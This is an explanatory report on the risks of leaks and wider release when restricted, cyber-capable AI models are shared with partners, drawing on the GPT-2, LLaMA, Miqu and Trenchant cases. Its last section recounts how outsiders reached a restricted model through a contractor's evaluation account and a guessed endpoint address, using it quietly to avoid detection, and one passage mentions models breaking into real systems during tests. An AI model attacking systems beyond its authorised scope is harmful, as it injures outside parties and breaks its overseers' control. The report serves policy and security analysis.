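# Risks of leaks and wider release when restricted AI models are shared with partner governments and firms

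## What it means to share a restricted AI model

A restricted AI model is one that its developer gives only to approved partners, which are firms, government bodies and outside testers. In some cases nobody else gets the model, while in others the public gets a version with safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use) and partners get one with fewer of them. Developers usually vet partners through a trusted-access programme, which also sets what each partner may do. Under general release, any customer can get the model.

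Developers have recently restricted models mostly because the models could be used in cyberattacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology and security firms under a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says the model can find sophisticated software vulnerabilities and demonstrate that they are exploitable (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). A bank's security team can use this ability to fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, but a criminal group can use it to attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

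The model helps defenders if they get it early, but it helps attackers whenever they get it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that an attacker needs only one exploit that works, while a defender has to cover every way in. Restriction gives defenders lead time, the period in which partners have a capability that is not yet available to everyone. Lead time runs out even if every partner behaves perfectly, because other developers catch up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that models with freely downloadable weights trail the best proprietary ones by six to twelve months. Those estimates are about general ability, but if they also hold for hacking skill, lead time is at most about a year.

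### Three forms of sharing

The simplest form of sharing is hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's machines and the partner sends in prompts and gets answers back. The partner never holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. According to Zhang, hosting lets the developer update safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a user's access or shut the whole system down. The developer can see which partner account a prompt came from, but not necessarily who typed it, and it cannot see what the partner does with the answers.

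Many partners prefer to reach a model through a cloud company they already use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry alongside the company's own service. Who can monitor a partner's use of the model then depends on terms between the developer and the cloud operator, and on Bedrock those terms changed twice in 2026. For earlier models, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and answers stayed inside AWS's systems and Anthropic never saw them. To use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which arrived in June, customers had to accept a setting that sent both prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review them. Anthropic called this a safety requirement, to catch new kinds of attack that got past its filters. Some customers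 with health data or European privacy duties said they couldn't accept it.

AWS has since reversed the arrangement. Its current *Data retention* page says that the June setting is a leftover with no effect, that AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days and does any human review, and that the developer receives nothing. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated checks cover all the traffic, that AWS staff may look at what a classifier flags, and that some large customers can have their data exempted from storage until the end of 2026. Both pages set these rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and don't mention the Mythos models, so they don't establish whether a Mythos partner's prompts are handled the same way. Where the rules apply, the developer has given up its direct view of how the model is used and relies on AWS to notice problems.

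The cloud operator also handles the withdrawal of access. AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or ignores its questions. The developer can have a model withdrawn from all customers, but it has to ask the operator to do it. InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to revoke all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government export-control directive.

A developer can have even less oversight and control when its model runs in a contractor's environment. In late 2024, according to Scientific American, Anthropic made its Claude models available on a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, with a security level up to "secret". In a later court filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its models it has no visibility into them, no technical means of control and no "kill switch".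 Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk on the ground that it was interfering in how the military used its technology. Still, the claim fits the purpose of a classified network, where the government and its contractor are the ones able to monitor a model and switch it off.

In the third form of sharing, the partner runs the model's weights on its own machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. According to a Vox account quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative came with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI also sold o3 to ordinary customers, so these precautions protected the weights themselves rather than a secret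 capability. OpenAI describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at three national laboratories, so one handover of weights can give users at several institutions access to the model.

Once the weights are on a partner's machines, the developer relies on the partner to monitor their use. The developer can require audits and deletion in the contract, but it can't disable the partner's copy remotely. Casper and colleagues note that when anyone can download a model, users can switch off any filter outside it and undo its internal safeguards with further training, and there is no reliable way to stop people using existing copies. A vetted laboratory has far less reason to do any of this than an anonymous downloader, but the file it holds is just as easy to alter and copy.

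Casper and colleagues discuss one halfway arrangement, split deployment, in which the user runs part of a model and the developer keeps some of its layers on a private server. The developer can then stop the whole model from working. But attackers have found it easy to reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with size. The constant traffic between the two parts also slows the model down.

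### What can leak

Leakage occurs when a restricted model, the use of it, or its capabilities reach people who were not approved. Five things can leak.

- Login credentials. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* tells customers to generate a long-term API key, a string of characters that their software sends with each request to prove it may use the model. Suppose an engineer at a partner leaves the key in some code she posts online. Whoever finds it can use the model as if they were the partner, until someone notices and cancels the key.
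- Weights. An administrator at a laboratory copies the file onto a drive and sells it. The buyer can run the model for good.
- Answers. An employee saves a large collection of the model's answers and passes them to a rival AI firm, which trains its own model on them. This is distillation, and it gives the new model some of the old one's abilities.
- The flaws the model has found. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. An intruder who steals one partner's list of unfixed flaws can start attacking without ever touching the model.
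- The model's own actions. A tester asks the model to break into a mock company's network, but someone has left the test machine connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a real company instead.

The last item fits the definition loosely, since no unapproved person has obtained the model. But the model has attacked outsiders' servers, and those outsiders may be able to copy any attack code it left there.

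Which of these losses a developer has to worry about most depends on how the model is shared. Hosted access keeps the weights off the partner's machines but does little to prevent the other four. A sealed government network does nearly the reverse. It puts the weights in the partner's building, but a stolen password is of little use to someone who can't get inside. For a cyber model, the most urgent loss may be the list of unfixed flaws, because a thief needs no further skill with AI to use it and the harm can begin the same day. But the list loses value as defenders install patches, while stolen weights do not.

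### Staged release and differential access

Developers rarely mean to restrict a model permanently, and they have an older practice, called staged release, for deciding when to widen access. The developer gives the model to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to go further. The term comes from OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI used it a little differently, releasing successively larger versions of the model, each of them to everyone.

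In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2. It withheld the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that OpenAI paused between releases to leave time to weigh risks and benefits. Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, what misuse had appeared, how much demand there was for good uses and how soon others would build the same thing.

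Alongside the public stages, OpenAI ran something close to a modern partner programme. It had four research organisations study the unreleased full model, and it published a legal agreement for sharing models of this kind. The results informed its final decision on release. Cornell researchers found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the full weights in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledging that it could not see every threat.

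By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version over five times as large. This removed much of the case for withholding the model, whatever OpenAI's partners found. GPT-2's calm release in 2019 is weak evidence about how releasing a model with cyber capabilities would go, because a model that finds exploitable flaws in banking software poses a different kind of risk from one that writes plausible prose. But in both cases, rivals' progress can push a developer toward release.

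Differential access concerns who should get a model first and how much of it, whereas GPT-2's staged release concerned when everyone should get the model. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It offers three approaches, which restrict access more tightly as a model's cyber capabilities grow.

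Under "promote access", developers open up lower-risk capabilities, such as those that free models already have, and encourage defenders to adopt them. Under "manage access", they control the distribution of medium-risk capabilities and give priority to chosen defenders. For example, a vetted security researcher might get a version that can prove a flaw is exploitable but refuses to plan a campaign against a named target, while everyone else gets the full safeguards. Under "deny by default", only a select few defenders get the highest-risk capabilities, which IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* puts at the level of a nation state's hackers.

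A deny-by-default policy still deliberately gives some defenders access. If a developer shut out every defender and a hostile state then stole the model or built an equal, nobody would be prepared. But the defenders most worth including, such as the makers of operating systems and security products, are also the ones attackers most want to break into. A model's category can also change. As defenders repair the flaws the model can find, the argument for keeping others out weakens, so the scheme includes some widening of access over time.

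### Two questions

Sharing a restricted model raises two questions. The first is how much each added partner increases the risk of leakage, in which outsiders gain the model or its capabilities. Each partner adds keys, staff and lists of unfixed flaws, though a careless partner adds much more risk than a careful one. The second is whether reciprocal arrangements contribute to escalation of access, in which access widens step by step from a few partners toward general release. Partners often give something in return for access, such as test results, security commitments or supplies, which could make each further step harder to refuse.

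Leaks and wider release are separate risks, and either can happen without the other. If a thief uses one partner's key for a month, the model has leaked, but the list of approved partners has not grown, and the developer may well shorten it. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-2 report no leak from any of the four research partners, yet access still widened from a handful of institutions to the whole world in nine months.

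Leaks and wider release can also affect each other. A leak might persuade a developer to cut partners off. It might instead persuade the developer that, since attackers now have the model, the remaining defenders should have it too. General release ends the risk of leaks for the released version, because everyone is then allowed to use it, but it does not change the harm an attacker can do with that version. If the released version has safeguards and partners keep one without them, the partners' version can still leak.

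## Earlier leaks through trusted partners: model weights and cyber exploits

Companies had lost control of restricted products before anyone had a restricted cyber model to share. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of the French AI company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Between 2022 and 2025, a manager at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for Western intelligence agencies, sold some of those tools to a broker in Russia.

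Trenchant's products were conventional exploits (code that breaks into a device through a flaw in its software), not AI models. The case still matters because the closed group was an alliance of governments and stolen exploits do the kind of harm that developers fear from a cyber model.

### LLaMA

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) offered the model to researchers who lacked the computing power to build their own. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and in tests it matched or beat much larger systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta called this a public release, but people had to apply. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta decided case by case and considered academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with governments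 or civil society groups. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Successful applicants received the model's weights, so they could run and alter it on their own machines.

On Friday 3 March, a link to LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Copies spread quickly, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA at home. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

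Meta had to rely on everyone who held the file, because any one of them could leak it. Its statement to the press named no culprit and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which leaves open whether an approved researcher passed the weights on or somebody got them by deceiving Meta. Stricter identity checks in a partner programme would help against an impostor, but they would do little about a real academic who believes that models should be free.

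Meta had few ways to respond. It sent GitHub a copyright notice about one user's copy, which then went offline. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, passed the notice on and warned his users against uploading the weights. These steps worked on companies that respond to legal notices but did not remove the copies on people's hard drives.

After the leak, Meta told reporters that it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Ending the programme would have shut out only people willing to ask for access. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. His point is a serious argument for widening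 access after a leak, because the remaining restrictions mostly burden people who obey them.

Meta widened access with its next model, Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 for almost anyone, including businesses, to download and use. It was probably heading that way before the leak, since it had described even the first LLaMA as a step toward "further democratizing access" to AI research.

In a letter of 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. They objected that Meta had let researchers download LLaMA "rather than centralizing and restricting access" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*). Hosted access, with the weights kept at Meta, would have prevented this leak, but it would also have made the model less useful to the researchers, who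 wanted to retrain it and study its inner workings.

The leak probably did modest harm, though it is hard to say how much. LLaMA became the most powerful language model that the public could download. CyberScoop judged that people could easily use it for spam or disinformation, while more harmful uses would take further training and a fair amount of skill. The AI researcher Stella Biderman pointed out in Computing that most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version. The leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread once they are out, but it offers little basis for predicting what would follow if the weights of a model that finds and exploits software flaws leaked.

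### Why a developer cannot undo a weight leak

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that models whose weights are deliberately published "come with no undo button", and the same is true of stolen weights. If outsiders instead gain hosted access, as they did to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the developer can close the account, and the outsiders keep only the answers they have already saved.

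After a leak, the developer also can't impose new safeguards on people who have the weights. If it discovers after a month that the model is better at writing malware than anyone had thought, it can add a filter for partners on hosted access, but anyone with the leaked weights can keep using the model without the filter. In the week after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each widely distributed model is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability in it.

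Further training can also quickly undo the model's internal safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of such retraining as minimal, and cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose. If a developer gives the public a safeguarded version and partners a less restricted one, a leak of either set of weights could therefore have much the same result, though a thief with the public version would have to retrain it first.

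Legal action reaches only some of the people involved, and licence terms deter only those who care about being sued. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's later models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Blumenthal and Hawley concluded that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*.

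That is true of the file, but the harm it can do shrinks over time. A leaked model's capabilities stay the same while other models improve. Once free models catch up with it, it gives attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. So a weight leak does harm mainly by taking away whatever lead time defenders had left. If the leak comes in the first month, they lose nearly all of it.

Hardware also limits who can benefit from leaked weights. Biderman's remark about LLaMA applies even more to the largest current models, which need specialised computers to run at a useful speed. An amateur who downloaded the weights would struggle to run them, but a state intelligence service or a criminal group with money to rent machines would not. The hardware requirement therefore offers little protection if a cyber model leaks.

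### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted the weights of a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed it behaved a lot like Mistral's models. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the file as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers.

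Far fewer parties had this model than had LLaMA, but an employee of one customer still leaked it. A developer that approves a company for access is trusting everyone there who can open the file, and it has usually met only a few of them. Like Meta, Mistral could not recall the weights. But Mensch said the company had made good progress since training the model, so the leak probably did it little harm.

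Mistral said in general terms where the leak came from, which Meta's statement did not do. A developer can trace a leaked copy to a customer by hiding a slightly different watermark in each customer's copy. Mensch mentioned the watermark but didn't say whether it had identified the customer, and with only a few customers Mistral may not have needed it. Even a perfect watermark can't identify the individual responsible, because everyone who works for the customer uses the same marked copy. Finding that person is up to the customer, which may prefer not to investigate thoroughly.

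### Trenchant

Trenchant belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris, which formed it in 2018 from two Australian firms. Its staff look for zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, and write exploits for them. It sells the results to intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The thief was Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency and rose to general manager of Trenchant. He stole eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises to customers including the Russian government. Trenchant had meant to sell this software only to the US government and select allies. The prosecutors'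 documents don't name Trenchant, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) does.

According to a second Department of Justice release, from the local US Attorney's office, the thefts took place from April 2022 to August 2025. The sales contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which Williams received $1.3 million, the release says. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on 29 October 2025. A federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026.

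Trenchant protected its code from outsiders by keeping it on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. This did not stop Williams, an insider who worked on the network as a "super user" and could see all its data, activity and logs. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that he copied the exploits in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, moved them to his own computer and sent them off under the name John Taylor.

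Background checks would not have helped much, because Williams had an excellent background. He was also well paid, earning more than $775,000 in 2024 according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. His lawyer and family described burnout, depression and money worries, while prosecutors described a taste for luxury. The prices were tempting in any case. In September 2023 the broker advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract to sell a single tool for $2 million.

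The same market exists for flaws that a restricted AI model finds. A security manager at a partner firm may have a list of dozens of serious, unfixed flaws in widely used software. The list is worth less than working exploits, but the difference is smaller if the model can also write the exploits. Williams' case gives some idea of what a buyer might offer that manager.

It is less clear whether the case shows that adding partners raises the risk of a leak. Williams worked for the supplier, and the leak did not come from any of the five governments that bought from it. He could have stolen the same code if Trenchant had sold only to the US government. But Trenchant was itself a trusted partner of the governments, and they had no direct control over who could copy its files. Williams acknowledged harming the intelligence services of both the United States and Australia, so a leak by one supplier's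 employee can harm several of the governments that rely on it.

Williams' lawyer disputed how closed the group was, telling the court that these were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Trenchant could have sold them to any customer without the government's permission. Prosecutors said the software was meant exclusively for the United States and select allies. Both descriptions may be accurate if the company chose to limit its customers. Many developers of restricted models also decide for themselves who gets access.

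#### Where the exploits went

On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury named the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it. The Treasury said the firm had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). The sanctions also cover a man officials suspect of belonging to Trickbot, a criminal gang known for ransomware. After Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, he sold the Russians at least one more tool.

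The extent of the damage is not public. When Williams pleaded guilty, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said foreign actors had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims. At the sentencing, she said the exploits would have given Russia access to millions of devices. The first statement is a guess, and the second describes only what access was possible. Outsiders can't check either because the court sealed the impact statements from Trenchant and the intelligence agencies.

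The financial loss is also uncertain. The prosecutors' $35 million figure matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for just two of the tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported.

In March 2026 Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that foreign spies and criminals had obtained. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers thought it might have begun as a US government capability. If they are right, tools built for a few approved users reached the people those users were trying to keep out. Prosecutors have not said which software the exploits Williams stole attacked, so their documents offer no basis for connecting his thefts to Coruna.

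#### Whether anyone could reverse it

Defenders can disable a stolen exploit but not stolen model weights. Once the software's maker patches the flaw and users install the patch, the exploit stops working for everyone, including the broker's customers. But someone has to tell the maker about the flaw, and the patch also disables the exploit for the agencies that paid for it. Those agencies might reasonably want to keep using it for a while, and during that time the broker's customers can use it too.

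Williams' contracts also promised him more money if he supplied updates that kept an exploit working after a patch, and in one case he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A patch also cannot recover what an intruder has already copied from a victim's phone. An FBI official said in the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* that the harm "cannot be undone".

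#### How investigators found him

Williams made the first sale in April 2022. Trenchant first learned of a problem thirty months later, in October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company started an internal inquiry and asked Williams, its new general manager, to oversee the person conducting it.

The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, but found that a former employee had improperly used the internet from an air-gapped device. In February 2025 Williams told a Trenchant developer by video call that the company was suspending him, and it later fired the developer. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome browser exploits. He denied it, saying that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. Prosecutors say that Williams stood by while a subordinate took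 the blame for what Williams had done.

The FBI had meanwhile opened its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams signed a $500,000 contract for another exploit and sent it to the Russians, and a few days later he discussed the thefts with agents. He told them that an insider could have carried the code out on a phone or an external drive, which was roughly how he had done it. On 6 August, forty months after the first sale, the agents showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

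The evidence they showed him came from the sales. Before sending the code, he had removed anything in it that pointed to himself or to Trenchant, and he knew what the network's logs recorded. A watermark in a model's weights might survive a similar attempt to remove it if the thief didn't know where to look, but a general manager probably would know or could ask.

Trenchant's failed inquiry is a warning to developers about relying on a partner to investigate its own leak. The people with enough access to run such an inquiry are often the ones who had enough access to steal. Asking the partner is still a natural first step when a restricted model leaks, since it has the logs and knows its staff. Trenchant's inquiry took months and probably led to an innocent man losing his job, and Williams sold another exploit after it ended.

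Williams wanted money, whereas whoever leaked LLaMA posted it on a public message board, and the leak was widely known within days. Someone who steals weights to sell them has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, and so does the buyer, because a developer that suspects nothing won't tighten its security. Theft for profit is therefore probably underrepresented among known leaks, compared with leaks by enthusiasts, and a partner programme with no known leaks may still have had one.

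## The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said only selected organisations would get it, through Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly began using the model the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on 21 April.

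Glasswing was still small at that point. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions about 40 other organisations. Nobody has reported that the group belonged to any of them.

### How the group got in

The group meets in a private channel on the chat service Discord and looks for information about AI models that companies have not released. Its members use bots to search public websites for details that developers have left exposed. According to a longer extract from Bloomberg's article, which Slashdot posted, one member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The member had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through the company that gave them this work.

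The group then guessed the online address of Mythos from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had exposed that pattern. Bloomberg named Mercor as the source but withheld the name of the company that had given the member access, citing security.

Hackers got into Mercor through a compromised open-source tool that it used, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. A developer can ask a contractor about its security but is unlikely to check every piece of software the contractor has installed.

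The group needed an account that the system accepted as well as the address. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the member's permission probably covered far more than the evaluation work required, and the main obstacle was finding each model's address. Keeping addresses secret is weak protection, since anyone who has seen a few can try to guess the next.

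### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group claimed

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to the model through the environment of one of its outside vendors, and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond that environment. The statement was early, so the lack of evidence may mean only that the investigators had just started. Some later accounts reported more than Anthropic had confirmed. devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post, says that Anthropic "publicly confirmed unauthorized access", but the headlines it cites describe an investigation.

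The rest of the story comes from one person, who asked Bloomberg for anonymity for fear of reprisal. This person said the group had used Mythos regularly since 7 April but had given it no cybersecurity tasks. It had asked for things like simple websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The person said the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the person backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access when Bloomberg's reporters saw it. The claim that access began on launch day is less certain, because it depends on the person's word and on documents that Bloomberg described but outsiders can't examine.

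The claim that nobody used Mythos for hacking is even weaker. A demonstration on one day can't show what several people did over two weeks, and anyone in the group would have had good reason to deny hacking. The person who made the claim may not have known what every other member typed. Anthropic could check the claim against its records of the group's prompts, if it kept them, but it does not appear to have published such a check.

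### Why this was not a theft of weights

The group used Mythos on machines they did not control. *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, an analysis for The Verge (Hart, 2026), attributes their access to insider knowledge and a lucky guess, with no "wholesale theft of the model". The group could use Mythos only while the account worked and the model stayed at an address they could find, whereas the people who downloaded LLaMA could keep running it whatever Meta did.

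Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by cancelling the account or correcting its permissions. It used the same power in June to disable some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to the US export-control directive, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reported.

Hosted access also gives investigators records to work from. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic can "log and track model use". If the group had asked for attack code, Anthropic might have a record of the request and the software at risk, and could warn the software's makers. But any exploit the group had already saved would have kept working after Anthropic cut off the group's access, until users installed a patch.

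### Two weeks of access

The Discord group had Mythos for about two weeks, far less than the thirty months that passed before Trenchant heard about its first stolen exploit. But Mythos works so fast that two weeks is a long time to have it. The Next Web recounts that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits in the morning.

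Defenders were using the same two weeks to repair their software. Mozilla said on 21 April that it had used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An outsider with the model could have looked for the same flaws while Mozilla was still working on them. A briefing that more than 250 security leaders helped to shape argued that the hard part is now deciding which flaws matter and fixing them before someone turns them into working exploits (Fortune, 2026). Glasswing was supposed to give defenders lead time for this work, but anyone else with access in the first fortnight had the same head start.

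It is not clear when Anthropic found out about the breach. Hart writes that a reporter uncovered it, and Anthropic's statement is consistent with that because it refers to a report. If Anthropic knew nothing before Bloomberg called, the group might have carried on for much longer if one of its members had not talked.

Hart argues that Anthropic can't have been monitoring closely enough, especially as so few organisations were supposed to have the model. In Anthropic's defence, an evaluator's job is to try a model on all sorts of tasks, so a request for a simple website from an evaluation account would look normal. Filters for malicious prompts would have flagged nothing if the group described its behaviour truthfully. But Anthropic could also have checked which accounts were using Mythos. With only around fifty approved organisations, an account from any other organisation should have stood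 out, unless the contractor was itself approved.

### What came out later

The date the group lost access does not appear to be public. On 23 April, the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access. Anthropic very likely closed the route soon after Bloomberg's call, since it knew which vendor to look at.

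Nobody had publicly named the contractor as of 29 April, according to devtake, and no later report appears to name it. Anthropic also does not seem to have published an account of what went wrong or what it changed.

Anthropic's later disclosures concern other problems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In three of them, someone had misconfigured an outside company's evaluation environment so that the models could reach the internet. These three incidents too began in systems that an outside company ran for testing, but no unapproved person was using the model.

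In October, Anthropic warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing that hackers or insiders could gain unauthorised access to its data, including information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in such filings, so the warning provides little evidence about the April case.

On 2 June, six weeks after the leak was first reported, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic may have decided that only one vendor was at fault and that new partners would not repeat the failure. It may equally have thought that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk of another leak.

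The incident also came while Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web noted that the dispute centred on how safely Anthropic could control its AI. The unauthorised use gave officials who doubted Anthropic's control an example to cite.

### Was a leak bound to happen?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He said each addition to the group made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

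His view is well supported even without the details of this incident. Partners such as Microsoft and Google employ huge numbers of engineers, and one employee of one customer leaked Mistral's model. The group in this case got in without great technical skill. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Hart that the breach illustrates "how wide the circle of people who may be able to do this is". She added that some of the others who want such a model are very well funded.

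Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow. A state's hackers are surely more capable than a few hobbyists, so they could probably have used the same route if they had known of it, but Lindner offered no evidence that they did so. Bloomberg asked more cautiously whether anyone else was using the model without permission.

On the other reading, the leak came from bad security at one contractor and had nothing to do with the number of Glasswing partners. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a report from the news agency AFP, says the group got in through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors. The group would still have got in even if all of Apple's engineers had behaved perfectly. The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a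 failure to govern the model. *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a summary of the case by the security research firm IANS, likewise urges companies to examine their AI vendors more closely.

The timing also counts against Lindner's explanation. He described a risk that grows as more people get access, but the group reportedly got in on the first day, through someone who was evaluating models for Anthropic. Developers need evaluators before they release any model, so this leak could have happened even if Anthropic had no partners.

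The second reading better explains how this leak happened, but it may place too much blame on the contractor. Anthropic itself chose the predictable addresses, one of the reported weaknesses, and probably also decided which models an evaluation account could open. Hart points out that the Mercor breach was known before the Mythos launch, so Anthropic had a warning that outsiders might know its naming pattern. Olejnik called the failure "entirely imaginable", of a kind the security industry has dealt with for twenty years.

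Contractors and partners are also harder to separate than this reading suggests. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as restricting access to secure "partner and vendor environments". Partner firms hire their own contractors. If a partner gives a contractor's staff access to Mythos, the same sort of leak could happen one step further from Anthropic, which would have even less chance of noticing it.

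Anthropic probably knows several facts that would help to decide between the readings, including whether it had approved the contractor to use Mythos. If it had, the contractor was effectively a partner, and the leak is an example of what Lindner warned about. If it had approved the contractor only for other models, an account had more permission than it should have.

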